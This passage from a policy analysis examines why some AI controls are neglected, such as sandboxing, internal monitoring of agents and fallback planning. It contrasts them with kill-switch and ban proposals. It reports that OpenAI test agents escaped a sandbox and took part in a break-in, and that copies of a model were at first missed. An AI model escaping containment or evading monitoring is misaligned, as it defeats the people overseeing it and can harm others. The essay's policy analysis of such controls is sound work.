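Sandboxing fits the definition best. Agents at OpenAI got out of a sandbox that staff believed was secure, and Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by mistake. No American or European law sets a standard for sandboxes, and no pollster seems to have asked about them. Companies spend money on sandboxes, and the July incident suggests they hadn't spent enough, but they publish too little about the spending for outsiders to tell.

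Monitoring of internal use was neglected until July 2026. It now has substantial support, at least at OpenAI, which has since concluded that monitoring would have caught the agents before the breach and now pays for the extra computing power it requires. State disclosure rules add modest support, because they require developers to describe their precautions but not to adopt any particular one.

Identity checks are also neglected. They might have spared Americans the June shutdown, and they would make it harder for banned users to return. But they reduce privacy, so some of the neglect may be a reasonable choice.

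Fallback planning probably belongs on the list, though the evidence that it is needed is weaker than for sandboxes. The June order did limited damage because Fable 5 was so new. But some security teams lost a tool that nothing else could replace, and a backup takes longer to arrange than a shutdown.

Companies revoke access every day, and governments have already ordered them to. Controls on release decisions have public support in polls and some law behind them. There is almost no polling on misuse monitoring and almost no law specific to it, but providers pay for it because criminals on their services are bad for business. They could cut it back to save money, since watching customers less closely might not break any law. Weight security has public support, law and commercial interest behind it, but it isn't yet good enough to stop the most capable states. There is little evidence that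 chip controls are needed, because better chips wouldn't have changed the outcome of any of these cases.

### Whether lay beliefs cause the neglect

People who imagine stopping AI by pulling a plug may ask politicians for an off switch, and politicians may then ignore other kinds of controls. The bills' names fit this explanation, since Congress had an AI Kill Switch Act and an AI Emergency Button Act in the same summer but no AI Sandbox Act. The timing also fits, as POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported the House bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in.

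Lieu's op-ed for the bill is even better evidence. Lieu opens with the agents' escape and concludes that a sandbox designed to contain a model had failed and that adequate guardrails would become harder to build. Lieu then proposes a switch rather than better sandboxes, comparing it to the ones on subways and jet skis.

The case against this explanation is stronger. The sponsors had a draft of the bill before OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident can't have inspired it. The graduated measures under its title came from policy researchers. Voters also support controls with dull names when asked about them. Seven in ten backed cybersecurity requirements for developers, even after reading an argument about their cost. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) similarly found that bipartisan majorities supported five proposals in Congress to regulate AI, among people who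 had found the argument about harm to innovation fairly convincing.

The lay picture of an off switch does not decide which controls get attention, because some controls that are nothing like a switch are not neglected. European legislators made weight security a legal duty in 2024, and companies pay for misuse monitoring.

The theory also can't explain why OpenAI neglected these controls before the public had any chance to. The company's engineers know that a model isn't a machine with a plug, but they still ran tests without monitoring and trusted a sandbox that leaked.

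Public beliefs about switching off AI may influence policy indirectly, through polls. Pollsters ask about things respondents will recognize, so they ask about off switches rather than sandboxes. Politicians can then cite 86% support for an off switch but have no figure to cite for sandboxes. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. An experiment could give legislative staff the same briefing with or without a poll on sandboxes, then ask which provisions they would put in a bill.

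### Research on public opinion and AI policy

Studies of AI policy suggest that the public has more influence over whether politicians pay attention to AI than over what they do about it. *Is technology governance changing* used text analysis to track how much the public, the media and policymakers discussed AI over time. The strongest relationship among the three groups was that public attention predicted policymakers' attention. This held only for discussion of AI in general or its role in economic innovation. Public discussion of social and ethical problems had no special influence.

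Even the positive result is only about attention, and passing a law takes much more than that. Both groups may also have reacted to the same news, with the public reacting faster.

Governments don't seem to learn much from public consultations on AI. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) describes research by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson on consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. Fewer than 1% of citizens took part, partly because of weak outreach and overly technical documents, and officials rarely showed whether the comments had changed anything. The lack of response is a bigger problem than the number of comments, because one good comment from a hospital about backups could be as useful as thousands of form letters, but nobody can tell whether officials read it.

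Lawmakers may also react to what they imagine voters will think. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* found that states with higher unemployment were less likely to adopt AI policies, with a similar pattern for inflation. It attributes this to legislators' worry about seeming inattentive to people's jobs. They might instead have been busy with the economy, but either explanation would apply to a control that voters have never heard of, since a legislator gets little credit for requiring it and can easily put it off.

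Opinion polls can't guide the details of a law. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* draws on about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. It finds broad support for regulation, but also many mixed or inconsistent views, and little trust in either companies or governments to regulate AI well on their own. Voters mostly leave it to others to turn these views into rules about who may stop which AI systems.

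### Lobbying, secrecy, difficulty and recent events

Industry lobbying is a good explanation for why laws of every kind are weak. New York dropped audits and reduced fines during negotiations, and Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* accuses AI companies of massive lobbying spending. Public Citizen campaigns against those companies, but the companies openly oppose state rules. Lobbying may also affect which controls get into bills. Companies have more reason to fight outside audits, which cost money and reveal secrets, than an off switch, which costs little for a company that can already turn off its hosted models.

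But public anxiety and the election are weakening the industry's campaign to block state laws, according to PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*. Lobbying also can't explain why OpenAI neglected precautions that would have spared the company a lot of trouble.

Secrecy better explains the neglect of sandboxing and internal monitoring. Before July 2026, outsiders didn't know how OpenAI confined its test agents or that nobody was watching them. Legislators can't regulate a weakness they don't know about, and journalists can't write about it. Secrecy doesn't explain the neglect of fallback planning, because every customer can find out which of its services depend on a hosted model.

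Technical difficulty matters most for chip controls and for protecting weights against states. It is a poor excuse for neglecting the other controls in the table. For example, writing a backup plan or testing from outside whether a sandbox can reach the internet requires no new science.

Recent events clearly affect what politicians propose. The summer's incidents led to hearings, bills and an executive order in California. But if events alone determined the proposals, sandboxes would have come first, since a broken sandbox was the most vivid part of the July story. Instead, Congress produced a bill with voluntary guidelines for agents. The lay picture may matter most here, by shaping which remedy politicians propose once an incident has created demand for one.

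Secrecy and the lack of organized supporters seem to explain the most, though none of these explanations fits every neglected control. National security officials support securing model weights, and companies that want to keep criminals out support misuse monitoring, but no particular group campaigns for fallback plans.

### Demands for a pause or a ban

Some people reject the off switch for the opposite reason. They think nobody could rely on one against an AI smarter than its operators, so companies shouldn't build an AI that smart.

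Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published by Sanders' office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

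The main argument for this approach is that nobody has shown that current methods will control stronger systems. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in November that these methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, Common Dreams reports. If his estimate is even roughly right, it would be reckless to wait to find out whether the switch works.

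The bill's definition of superintelligence is a problem because it includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator could argue that some models on sale in 2026 already qualify. The bill is presumably meant for more powerful systems, but the agency would have to supervise the destruction of any system that met the definition.

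A ban would depend on the same controls as a switch. Destroying a model means finding every copy, which OpenAI at first failed to do with its own research model. The destruction would also fail if someone had already stolen the weights. However, the Sanders and Casar proposal would have the agency monitor frontier systems at every stage, including the internal tests that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out.

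Public support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. In the June survey, support for a temporary ban fell sharply when the other choice was mandatory safety standards. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, later asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar plan without offering that choice, and 68% supported the plan, including 63% of Republicans. Its question also combined a ban with a pause that would end once there were rules, so people who mainly wanted rules had a reason to support it.

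Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt data center construction until national safeguards exist. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, presents this as a way to slow AI down. In an AI Policy Institute poll, support for banning new data centers in voters' own communities fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. A construction moratorium would limit future computing power but leave every existing model running.

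On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They argue in the complaint that no other industry is allowed to treat unsafe products that "could kill us all" as inevitable. The case, also covered in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. The main such law normally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult in a case about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

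One of the four plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, also supports the AI Kill Switch Act. The two positions are consistent because a switch can be good enough for today's models but too uncertain to justify building much stronger ones. A court order against new models wouldn't help anyone stop an existing one, so the controls in the table would still be needed even if the plaintiffs won completely.

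### Burnham's call for lasting human control

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has asked for something broader than a switch and less drastic than a ban. On November 30, 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He warned that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that nobody could guarantee to control. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails he wants other countries to accept:

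- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The first guardrail is useful because it puts noticing a problem before stopping it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in July, but it didn't understand what they were doing. A law based on this guardrail would have to cover monitoring, including inside laboratories, as well as shutdown.

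Burnham hopes to turn these principles into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but countries that sign may still disagree about what stepping in requires. "AI does what we want" also doesn't specify who "we" are, which matters to Europeans who lost access to Claude because of an American order.

Burnham's domestic plans are more concrete. A pending cybersecurity bill would impose stricter rules on data centers and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government has also budgeted £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This money mostly helps potential victims withstand an attack, which is worth doing because such defenses work against models that nobody can switch off.

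### How a crude demand can produce a good law

A vague public demand doesn't have to lead to a bad law. In the fall of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Its manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poisonous chemical without testing the mixture for safety, which the law didn't require. Officials could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. People wanted the government to keep poison out of medicine, but few had views about how. Congress had been arguing over a drug bill since 1933, and in 1938 it passed a version that required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

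The parallel with AI is fairly close. In June 2026, officials also used a law meant for something else to stop a product, and legislators already had drafts of a better law. The public made reform urgent in 1938, and the rule that specialists provided did far more than let officials seize bad medicine faster.

An AI law could fail if its title alone satisfied everyone. A company could demonstrate that it can turn off its chatbot, which it could already do, and politicians could announce that they had dealt with the problem, without the sandboxes in AI laboratories becoming any safer. The drug law avoided this outcome because it changed what companies had to do before selling a drug.

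Legislators could require the less familiar controls too, because voters who want an off switch have no obvious reason to oppose them. A bill could keep "kill switch" in its title and make companies test their sandboxes, monitor their own agents and help customers prepare for a shutdown.
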